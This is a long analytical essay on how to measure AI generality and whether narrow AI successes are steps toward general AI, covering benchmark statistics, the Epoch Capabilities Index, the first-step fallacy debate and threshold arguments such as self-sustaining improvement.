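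Someone who adopts this measure still has to choose which resource to count. ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments on which OpenAI reported Astra's score, counts actions. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) considers data, time, computing power and risk, and describes the "opinionated decision" to combine them into the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment on first contact. The test compares this number with how many actions people need. A system that solves a puzzle in 20 actions after $100 of computing beats one that takes 200 actions and $1, but it would lose if cost were the measure. In practice, systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests.

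Legg and Hutter had already argued against including the use of computing resources in the definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. This objection does not apply to how efficiently a system learns from experience, since their own measure favours agents that learn quickly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

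How well a system performs can also differ from how well it learns. A system that could do every existing office job but learn nothing new would count as very general on a list of jobs, but would do badly on Chollet's measure. A child would do badly on the list and well on Chollet's measure. Anyone who wants to place both on a single scale has to decide how much present ability is worth compared with the ability to learn.

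A 2026 proposal measures narrowness by the amount of human adjustment a system needs. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls the stage between narrow and general AI "adaptive", and defines an adaptivity index for a system over a range of tasks:

α = (1 − *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ) · ρ

Here *h* is the average number of settings people have to choose for each new task, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number they would choose for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If specialists need 50 settings per task, and a system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, its index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needs all 50 gets zero, however well it performs.

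The index measures how much adjustment a system needs to take on a new task, and it allows for every degree between Deep Blue and a system that needs none. Kriuk admits that it is crude and that developers could cheat by hiding choices inside the training process. The index also counts a choice between two entirely different designs as one setting, just like the choice of a single number. And Kriuk counts choosing a prompt as a form of tuning, although part of any prompt only tells the system what the user wants, which a human expert would also need to know.

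### Scales built on human abilities

Other proposals compare AI systems with people. They don't try to measure all possible minds, but their scores are easier to interpret. *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades systems on generality and on performance compared with people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the scheme rated the leading language models of the time "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level, and no public system had yet reached "Competent AGI".

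A chart with two axes can put A and B in different places without anyone having to say how much breadth makes up for how much depth. But the generality axis still summarises many kinds of task, so someone has to decide which kinds there are and how many a system must handle to move up.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) goes further and gives each system a percentage score. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an influential account of how human mental abilities are organised. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. Their results were uneven, strong where knowledge helps but very weak in storing long-term memories.

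The total behaves like the plain average in the three-system example. A system with no long-term memory could still reach 90%, while under a geometric mean it would get zero. The average suits people who see memory as one useful ability among ten, but anyone who thinks that a lack of memory limits the use of all the other abilities, so that a system without it can't hold down a job, should prefer something closer to the geometric mean.

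Aguilera Briones argues that *Levels of AGI*, the percentage score and Chollet's measure are three different quantities. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checked whether several families of definition supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance did. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and other people might score them differently. His main point still holds because the definitions count different things: work done, abilities possessed and skills acquired.

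### Degrees without a single dimension

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect these proposals to differ, because they think that generality has many dimensions and that any single number for it is arbitrary. To produce such a number, we would have to sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight the types, measure performance on each, and choose a formula, perhaps one that heavily penalizes failure at something important. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, they say, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

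Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one real capacity lies behind performance at all these tasks, even in people. If one did, a defender of the single scale could argue that the weights were not arbitrary. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, but there is little reason to think that it draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. If we leave vision out, we ignore a large part of human cognition. They also point out that we tend to test for what people happen to be good at. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all of their plans would fail in the deep sea.

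This argument works well against precise totals but less well against comparisons. If everyone agrees to use an average in which each kind of task counts for at least 20% and at most 50%, C ranks above A and B whatever the exact weights are. C's lowest possible total is 41.5, still above B's 40, and C beats A under every allowed weighting. The order of A and B remains unsettled, because A's total can be anything from 20 to 50. So partial agreement about weights can settle some rankings and leave others open. A consumer price index is similarly arbitrary, because it depends on which goods go in the basket, but if nearly every price has doubled, every reasonable basket shows a large rise.

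Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this kind of allowance themselves when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". GPT-3 is likewise more general than Deep Blue by almost any plausible metric. But a claim that Astra is three times as general as GPT-3 would depend on the details of one formula.

Progress from narrow to general AI can be gradual even if no single number measures it. If engineers keep adding abilities to a system without making it worse at anything, each version ranks higher than the last on every reasonable scale. But without an agreed scale, nobody could say how far along the system is.

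How much a single number leaves out is partly an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses much information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. If systems that are good at mathematics were nearly always good at law, programming and biology too, and by similar margins, one number would describe them well.

### Whether test scores move together

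Psychologists have studied the human version of this question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed that a single factor, *g*, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to language models. It uses scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in late 2025. Developers had reported only 42% of the possible scores, so most of the paper's calculations cover fewer models and tests.

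His method, principal component analysis, shows how much of the variation in many scores a single number can capture. It starts by rescaling each test so that the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one model to another. This sum is the first principal component. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains a share of the total variation equal to

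(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

The share is 20% for five unrelated tests and 100% for five perfectly correlated ones. A correlation of 0.875 between every pair of tests gives a share of 90%.

Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variation among the 19 models with scores on all five tests in his core set, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The five tests had almost equal weights in this component, so it was close to a plain average of the rescaled scores. In human test results, the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variation. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), which Krakauer cites, found a common factor that explained about 66% across 591 models and 12 tests. That study used a different statistical method and a much larger sample, so the gap between 66% and 90% does not show a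 change over time.

Krakauer also looked for such a change directly by dividing the models into periods and repeating the analysis on four of the tests, leaving out the one on advanced science.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
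| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the figure fell from 92% to 64% because models became more specialised. Until early 2024 most laboratories were building larger versions of similar models, which improved at everything together. After that, some developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and others tuned them for programming or gave them tools.

The explanation is plausible, but the last figure is weak evidence for it. One unusual model among four can change the correlations completely, and Krakauer notes that four models are too few to test whether a second factor had appeared. The tests had also become too easy. Once the best models all score above 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental, which lowers the correlations even if the models have not specialised. He also found a fall from 92% to 77% on all five tests between the two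 middle periods, which is better evidence, although each period has only seven models.

Krakauer finds another sign of specialisation in the scores that remain once the first component is removed. Seven of the ten correlations between these remaining scores are negative, and the ten average −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. But most of this result follows from the arithmetic. When the tests have equal weights, removing the first component forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to zero, so a model that is above zero on one test must be below it on at least one other. If the remaining scores also vary equally, the average correlation has to be −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative, because competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. There may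 therefore be two smaller groups of abilities beneath the general one.

### What a common factor can come from

A strong first component shows that one number summarises the scores well, but not that one ability causes them. Spearman's critics made this point about human test scores long ago. Godfrey Thomson, for example, argued that tests would correlate if each drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them.

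Time could also explain the correlations between language models' test scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer models likewise tend to be better at everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations for that reason alone. Krakauer estimated how much each test score rises with release date and subtracted the trend. The first component's share on the five tests fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests remained positively correlated. Time therefore accounts for part of the common factor, but models that score well for their release date on one test still tend to do so on the others.

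Shared training data could explain much of the rest. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text that include mathematics, code and science. A developer who gathers more and better text will improve a model's performance in all three at once, even if the model uses unrelated methods for each. Developers also work to raise scores on the benchmarks they know their customers look at. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the tests measure achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and skill, and found little evidence that they measure an ability to solve new problems. Chollet's worry about bought skill applies here, because a company with enough money to buy one skill can usually buy several.

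The choice of systems matters even more to the question of narrow and general AI than the cause of the correlation does. All of Krakauer's subjects are language models. Suppose that three such models score 10, 20 and 30 on a chess test and 20, 40 and 60 on a law test. The correlation is perfect, and one number per model captures both scores. Now add a chess engine that scores 100 on chess and 0 on law. The correlation drops from 1 to −0.63. The first component still explains about 82% of the variation, but it now contrasts chess with law, so a high value indicates a specialist rather than a more able system. Language models can therefore fit on one dimension that has no place for Deep Blue.

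### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a widely used attempt to put many language models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models often have scores on different ones, and these gaps make it impossible to compare all the models by averaging their scores on the same set of benchmarks.

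Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing. It gives each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the known scores. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, a model at 140 50%, and a model at 150 73%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, the model at 150 should score only 27%.

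This lets Epoch AI compare models that have never taken the same test. If a 2024 model shares some tests with a 2022 model and others with a 2026 model, its results link the other two. The S-shaped curve also accounts for scores near 0% or 100%, which may hardly change even when capability rises a lot.

The zero point of the index is a convention. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, so a model at 150 is not one and a half times as capable as a model at 100. Differences are more meaningful, because with a slope of 0.1, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale.

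Nobody has to set the weights by hand, but Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks, and a different selection could rank the models differently. The formula also assumes that each model has only one capability. This works tolerably well if scores are as strongly correlated as Krakauer found, but it works badly for specialists. Suppose that a chess engine scores 99% on a chess benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and 1% on a general-knowledge benchmark with a difficulty of 120, and that both slopes are 0.1. The chess result implies a capability of about 196, and the knowledge result implies about 74. If the index included dozens of other benchmarks that the engine also failed, the best fit would be close to the lower number, and the formula would predict a score of almost zero on the chess benchmark instead of 99%.

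## The argument that narrow successes are not steps toward general AI

Ranking two AI systems on a scale doesn't show whether building one helped anyone build the other. To find out whether narrow successes lead to general AI, we have to look at the development path. The best-known argument that they do not is more than sixty years old and began with machine translation.

### The first-step fallacy

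In the early 1950s, researchers built mechanical dictionaries that replaced the words of one language with those of another. Many of them concluded that a working translator was close. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and philosopher, disagreed. *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (Nirenburg, 1996) credits him with the field's first sober assessments. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar Hillel, 1959) called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim. He thought his colleagues had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard.

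In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus quoted this assessment and found the same pattern of early success and unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition. He blamed researchers' optimism on the assumption that "thinking is a continuum". Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, in an anthology they edited in 1963, had put existing programs at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence" and written that nobody had shown any insurmountable obstacle to reaching human intelligence. Dreyfus replied with a parody in which a fifteenth-century alchemist says the same about turning base metals into gold. He added that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and learned about the atomic nucleus.

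Dreyfus later borrowed Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement in AI programs, however trivial, counts as progress along such a continuum. Mitchell quotes a comparison that Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said the belief was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In Mitchell's 2021 paper, the first of four fallacies is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Her examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, GPT-3 and Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

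### What the argument proves

The argument has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is sound:

1. A method can succeed at many narrow tasks and still be unable to do something that general AI requires.
2. So success at narrow tasks does not guarantee that the method will lead to general AI.

A narrow success is evidence that current methods lead to general AI only if it is more likely when they do than when they stop short, and its strength depends on how much more likely. To take invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods lead all the way to general AI and a 50% chance that they stop short. If methods that lead all the way have a 95% chance of mastering chess, and methods that stop short have a 90% chance, success at chess raises the probability that current methods lead all the way from 50% to only about 51%. For a task where those chances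 are 60% and 10%, success raises it from 50% to about 86%.

The ambitious version says that narrow successes are no progress at all, and it needs stronger premises:

1. General AI requires some particular ingredient.
2. Current methods cannot supply that ingredient, however far engineers extend them.
3. Nothing else that comes out of this work, such as components, tools or knowledge, helps anyone to build a system that has the ingredient.
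4. So success with current methods is no progress toward general AI.

People who argue this usually defend the claim that narrow AI is missing something, and say little about whether the rest of the work is useful. The people who improved cart wheels contributed to the car even though carts have no engine, so work on narrow AI could contribute to general AI even if something is missing.

### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

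Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He agreed that a program that does one thing well is not intelligent, but thought Dreyfus misjudged progress by looking only at finished programs. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aircraft, while many of the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners could not have built one. A maturing field can look stagnant to outsiders when it moves from crude complete machines to specialised technical problems.

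Papert also complained that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether computers can play chess, when he should have asked how well they can play and with how much computing power. Dreyfus had classed draughts (checkers) as an activity that computers could master and chess as one they mostly could not. He admitted that the games differ in degree, but said that this "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind", because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially.

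By Papert's figures, a player has about 7 legal moves in a typical draughts position and about 30 in a typical chess position. Looking six moves ahead therefore means examining 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in draughts and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. Searching chess to the same depth in the same time would take a computer about 6,200 times as fast. That gap was enormous in 1965, but faster machines could close it. In Adler's terms, this difference between the games is at most superficial. Papert also arranged a game in which a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, beat Dreyfus.

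The dispute about chess was part of a broader one about how large an intelligent system must be. Papert thought that intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and operating on it, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large. If so, the failures of small programs would be weak evidence against their methods. He thought the main obstacles were shortages of money and skilled people.

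The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Mitchell quotes, thinks that the steady improvement of computer chips kept researchers in a dead end, because each faster machine made them feel they were making progress. Either Papert's view or Brooks's could be true of a given method, but Brown and colleagues' eight language models mostly improved with size, which fits Papert's view better.

Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, described the disagreement fairly in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Both sides agreed that progress was slow, but Dreyfus took this as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while his opponents considered it normal for hard problems. Oettinger thought new evidence might one day settle the matter.

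### Moving closer without being on the way

The monkey's climb also shows that a dead end can count as progress on the same scale as a method that works. If the moon is overhead, climbing a 20-metre tree brings the monkey 20 metres closer to it, or about one part in 19 million of the distance, even though no amount of tree-climbing leads to a rocket.

Mitchell's statement that narrow intelligence is "on a continuum with" general intelligence combines two claims. The first is that narrow and general systems share a scale, and the second is that improving narrow systems is a way of building general ones. A person can accept the first and deny the second, which is roughly the position of Peter Voss, an early AGI researcher. In *Essentials of general intelligence: the direct path to AGI* (Kurzweil Library, 2002), Voss wrote that the degree of generality "varies along a continuum", and he counted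 animal-like abilities as well as human ones. But he wanted researchers to build a system with a core ability to learn new skills, and he did not expect a collection of specialised skills to add up to such a system.

### Common sense as the missing ingredient

People who make this argument usually say that narrow systems lack common sense. Bar-Hillel gave the classic example in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959). A boy is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where children play. Readers choose the second meaning because they know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing instrument. A translation program would need to know this and countless other facts about the world, and Bar-Hillel thought that no program could.

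Dreyfus extended the argument to much of human thought. In 1965 he described three abilities that he believed digital computers could not have: a vague awareness of things outside the focus of attention, a sense of which features of a situation are essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He concluded that only an entirely different sort of computer could handle everyday language.

For decades the evidence supported them. Almost forty years later, one specialist, Elliott Macklovitch, still largely agreed, and titled a 1996 paper *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. But by 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages, along with chess and Go, among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Today's language models, which run on digital computers, have little trouble with sentences like the one about the pen.

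This history supports the modest version of the argument but counts against the ambitious one. Bar-Hillel was right that the mechanical dictionaries were nowhere near good translation, but wrong that the missing knowledge was out of reach for any program. Networks trained on large amounts of text picked up enough of this knowledge to choose the right word, without engineers writing down the facts about boxes and pens one by one, as he had imagined they would have to.

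Mitchell's own account of common sense is broader. It includes what infants know about space, time, causes, objects and other people, and the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. In 2021 she wrote that no one yet knew how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines. She also observed that "common sense" had become an umbrella term for whatever the best AI systems lack. That usage makes the argument impossible to refute, because AI systems then lack common sense by definition. Anyone who claims that common sense is a barrier therefore has to name testable abilities.

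By 2021, machines had outscored people on several tests of reading comprehension and language understanding, but Mitchell pointed out that some had done so through shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that give away the answer. A high score on a familiar kind of question is therefore weak evidence of common sense. Tasks that a system has not seen before are harder to pass this way, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of abstraction.

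Goertzel, a critic of language models, wrote in 2023 that they could do things that many experts had expected only from systems with human-level competence overall. He found them surprisingly good at commonsense reasoning about ethics, but poor at working out what other people think and at keeping track of how the world works. Given this mixture, common sense looks more like a collection of abilities that language models acquired at different times and to different degrees than a single ingredient that a system either has or lacks.

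Whether common sense requires a body is less settled. According to Oettinger, Dreyfus came to think that digital computers were limited less by being mindless than by having no body. People who deal with the world through their bodies notice what is relevant without sorting through everything else. Mitchell defends a similar view. One of her examples of a game that was far beyond AI in 2021 is charades, which takes acting as well as language. But GPT-3 learned to translate and answer questions from text alone, so those abilities don't require a body. Others still may, such as doing housework in a stranger's home.

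### Goertzel's claim about building broad systems

Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis is that building broad systems is a different kind of work from building narrow ones. This is a claim about how systems are built, not about something a system might lack, such as common sense. He named the hypothesis in 2014, though he and others had discussed the idea long before.

Narrow successes might not be steps toward general AI because an engineer who builds a narrow system can use everything that stays fixed about its task. Deep Blue's designers knew that it would evaluate only chess positions, so they could build in features such as king safety. The designer of a general system cannot rely on such facts, because the system has to handle situations that the designer did not anticipate. Any assumption built in to help with one task is liable to hinder the system on another.

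In 2023 Goertzel applied this thinking to language models and concluded that improving them step by step was not a viable way to reach human-level general AI. He blamed their basic design for many weaknesses, including invented facts, trouble with long chains of reasoning, and a lack of deep creativity and self-direction. He quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who called language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. *The Better AI Gets, the Further We Seem from AGI* (2026) reports that LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still consider such models insufficient, and describes growing interest in additions such as explicit models of how the world works.

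Goertzel concluded only that step-by-step improvement would fail "in practical terms given realizable amounts of compute resources", which does not rule out that a large enough model could succeed. He also thought that language models could become important components of a general system. If they can, building them was progress toward general AI, even if they will never be general by themselves. Goertzel therefore rejects a premise that the ambitious version of the first-step argument needs.

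In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from systems, such as neural networks, in which these abilities simply emerge from lower-level processes. In 2023 he acknowledged that this was partly out of date, because language models handle complex language well.

The hypothesis is hard to test. Goertzel (2014) said in *Artificial General Intelligence* that human-level general AI may be fairly easy to recognise, for example by whether a robot can graduate from university, but that ways of measuring partial progress are more controversial. Without an accepted measure, it is difficult to show that a line of work is making no progress toward general AI.

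It is also unclear how much the work has to change before it is "qualitatively different". GPT-6 Astra's work on prime numbers goes beyond the limit Goertzel set for the 2023 models. A supporter of the hypothesis could call the addition of large-scale reinforcement learning to GPT-3's kind of training the qualitative change, while an opponent could call it one more improvement. To make a prediction, Goertzel would have to say in advance which additions count as qualitative changes.

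### Deutsch's claim that AI and AGI are opposites

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, makes the stronger claim in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) that AI and AGI are "almost the opposite of one another". An ordinary AI has to be obedient because its makers want it to do a specified job, whereas a general intelligence has to be able to come up with answers nobody could specify, including answers to questions nobody had thought to ask.

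Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, uses chess to explain why improving narrow AI does not lead to general AI. The tree of possible continuations is far too large to search completely. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from narrowing the program's attention to the branches likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could learn chess, but it could also decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Chess programs play well because their designers have excluded such ideas. Deutsch concludes that adding more predetermined functions to a program will never make it general.

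Deutsch thinks narrow AI lacks the ability to create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. When TNO's interviewer pointed out that AI had discovered new antibiotics, Deutsch replied that it had probably matched the properties of chemicals with those of cells, and that this is not explanatory knowledge. He even thinks that building AI systems that can explain their own decisions leads away from AGI. The statement "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" appears in Clifford Siskin's summary of Deutsch's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*.

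Deutsch thinks that general AI is possible and not necessarily far off. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that the field had made no progress whatever in six decades, but that it might need only a single idea. His reason was that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, although their DNA differs very little. However, evolution made that small change to an ape's brain, which could already see, remember and plan. If general AI needs similar abilities as a foundation, building them is progress toward it, even if one idea is still missing.

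His description of chess programs is only partly right. AlphaZero did search more narrowly than its rivals, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. But its method could also handle a wider range of games.

Language models are a bigger problem for his argument. Deutsch says that programmers will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. GPT-3's makers did this, training it to predict the next word. Yet nobody specified that it should translate, unscramble words or do arithmetic. A fixed training objective can evidently produce abilities well beyond those its makers specified. Deutsch could reply that none of these abilities amounts to creating explanations or choosing one's own goals, and that was true of GPT-3. But then his argument depends on what such systems still fail to do rather than on how people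 train them.

Deutsch has since accepted a test that could prove him wrong. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. If OpenAI built such a model by extending its present ones, progress in AI would have been progress in AGI.

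### Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as steps

Mitchell's three examples have turned out very differently. The best way to judge whether a system was a step toward general AI is to look at what the builders of later, more general systems took from it.

Deep Blue contributed very little to later AI research, because its handmade knowledge of chess was useless for anything else. According to American Heritage, most people soon saw its victory as showing that chess could be reduced to a mass of complex calculations. The sceptics were right about Deep Blue, since beating the world champion did not bring anyone much closer to a machine that could hold a conversation.

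Watson looked more promising because its task involved language and general knowledge. IBM called it a first step into a new era of computing. Watson used many separate programs to analyse a question, search documents for possible answers and score the evidence for each. Today's agents also search documents, but their ability to use language comes from a single large network trained on text, a design that owes little to Watson. Success at a task much broader than chess therefore does not guarantee that the method behind it will last.

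Mitchell was wrong to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this denial misguided in 2021, given the importance of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. He agreed with Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data and tasks with very little. Few-shot learning matters because it narrows that gap. Astra may still fall short of general AI, but it handles a far wider range of work than GPT-3 did, and its makers built it by adding to GPT-3's method rather than replacing it.

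Another reply to Mitchell, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* (2021), puts invented numbers on the difference. If general intelligence is 100% and chess is 0.001%, the reviewer guesses that GPT-3 is at 1%. Measured in powers of ten, GPT-3 is then closer to general intelligence (two away) than to chess (three away), as the reviewer says. By subtraction, though, it is 99 percentage points from general intelligence and less than one from chess. The example mostly shows how much the impression of closeness depends on the choice of scale.

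The reviewer's other point is stronger. Methods for one game often carry over to others. DeepMind's AlphaGo played only Go, for example, but its successor MuZero learned several board games and Atari video games without being told their rules. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both mastered chess, but only AlphaZero did so by reinforcement learning, which companies now also use to train language models. Deep Blue's success therefore led to almost nothing more general, while AlphaZero's contributed to more general systems. Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that we can learn little from an achievement alone, but we can learn more from the method behind it.

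Even experts struggle to tell at the time whether a method will prove useful. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools in early AI, one that used logic to manipulate symbols and one that used statistics and took the brain as its model. The perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s, belonged to the second school. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence, a clear case of first-step thinking. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Papert published a book showing how few problems such perceptrons could solve. Yet Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks, so this first step did contribute to later progress, though that took about fifty years, much larger networks, far more data and better training methods.

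## How gradual improvement could produce a new kind of ability

Deep neural networks grew out of the perceptron mostly by gradual improvement, yet they can do things that no perceptron could. Water also gains new properties when heating makes it boil, but physicists can explain why that happens at a particular temperature. Anyone who expects general ability to appear at a threshold needs to explain what builds up and why a little more of it makes such a difference. There are three common explanations: improvements might begin to sustain themselves, a machine might become able to run any program, or several parts might be of little use until they all work.

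### Improvement that sustains itself

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split and release more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the previous one. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, but if *k* is above 1, it grows until something stops it.

The same arithmetic can describe AI research. Suppose that each improvement to AI systems leads to *k* further improvements on average, because better systems help to find them. The first improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total is

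1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

| *k* | Total improvements, including the first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Raising *k* by 0.09 adds less than half an improvement to the total if *k* starts at 0.5, but 90 improvements if it starts at 0.9. A gradual rise in *k* can therefore lead to progress that keeps going without outside help once *k* reaches 1.

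Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the nuclear comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that adding a little uranium moves *k* smoothly from just below one to just above it, and that a runaway reaction involves no special kind of neutron. In Adler's terms, the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that runs away is superficial, however large its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a runaway process in AI is a system that builds a smarter system, which then builds an even smarter one.

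Alan Turing had made a similar comparison 75 years earlier. He was answering the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who had objected that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared an idea presented to a mind with a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. He thought that in most human minds an idea gives rise to less than one further idea on average, but that in a small proportion of minds an idea can grow into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him clearly below the threshold for such growth, and he asked whether a machine could be above it.

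Turing admitted that this argument was not convincing. If he was right about people, the threshold doesn't separate general minds from narrow ones, because people on both sides of it can learn to cook, read and drive.

A reaction with *k* above 1 can also be slow. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* reached about 1.0006 and the power doubled about every two minutes, so the team could control it by hand. The speed depends on the length of each generation as well as the size of *k*. If *k* is 1.1, the number of improvements per round grows about 2.6-fold over ten rounds. That takes five years if each round requires six months to train a new model, and ten days if each round takes a day.

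*k* also might not stay above 1, since researchers may find the easiest improvements first. If *k* starts at 1.5 and falls by a fifth every round, each round produces more improvements at first and then fewer, for a total of about 8.8. AI would then cross the threshold and have a burst of progress, but not runaway growth.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is sceptical for a more general reason. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that feedback loops are common but rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. The group would find the argument strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. It also notes that the loop might begin once AI reaches human level in AI development, possibly well before anyone recognises it as human-level in general. Self-sustaining improvement could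 therefore start with a fairly narrow system that is good at AI research.

The pace of research could provide evidence against this mechanism. If people's own efforts produce *h* improvements a month and each leads to *k* more, the long-run pace is *h*/(1 − *k*) a month. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the pace from 2*h* to 5*h*. So if AI systems take over more of the research while human effort stays the same, and progress does not speed up, then *k* is not getting close to 1. That could happen even if AI did most of the work, because limited computing power or slow experiments could still hold progress back.

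### The jump to universality

Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a machine he designed in the 1820s but never finished, was meant to calculate one family of functions, the polynomials. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. To find the next square, the machine adds 2 to 7 and then adds the resulting 9 to 16. For any polynomial, repeatedly taking the gaps between the gaps eventually reaches a constant, so a machine that can only add can calculate any polynomial with enough columns.

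Babbage then realised that he could feed the machine's results back into the column that held the differences, which he described as the machine eating its own tail. If each new difference equals the latest result, for instance, the machine produces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a sequence that no polynomial can generate. This idea led him to design the Analytical Engine, which would have read instructions from punched cards and used its earlier results to choose its next step. Computer scientists call a machine of this type universal, or Turing-complete, because it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

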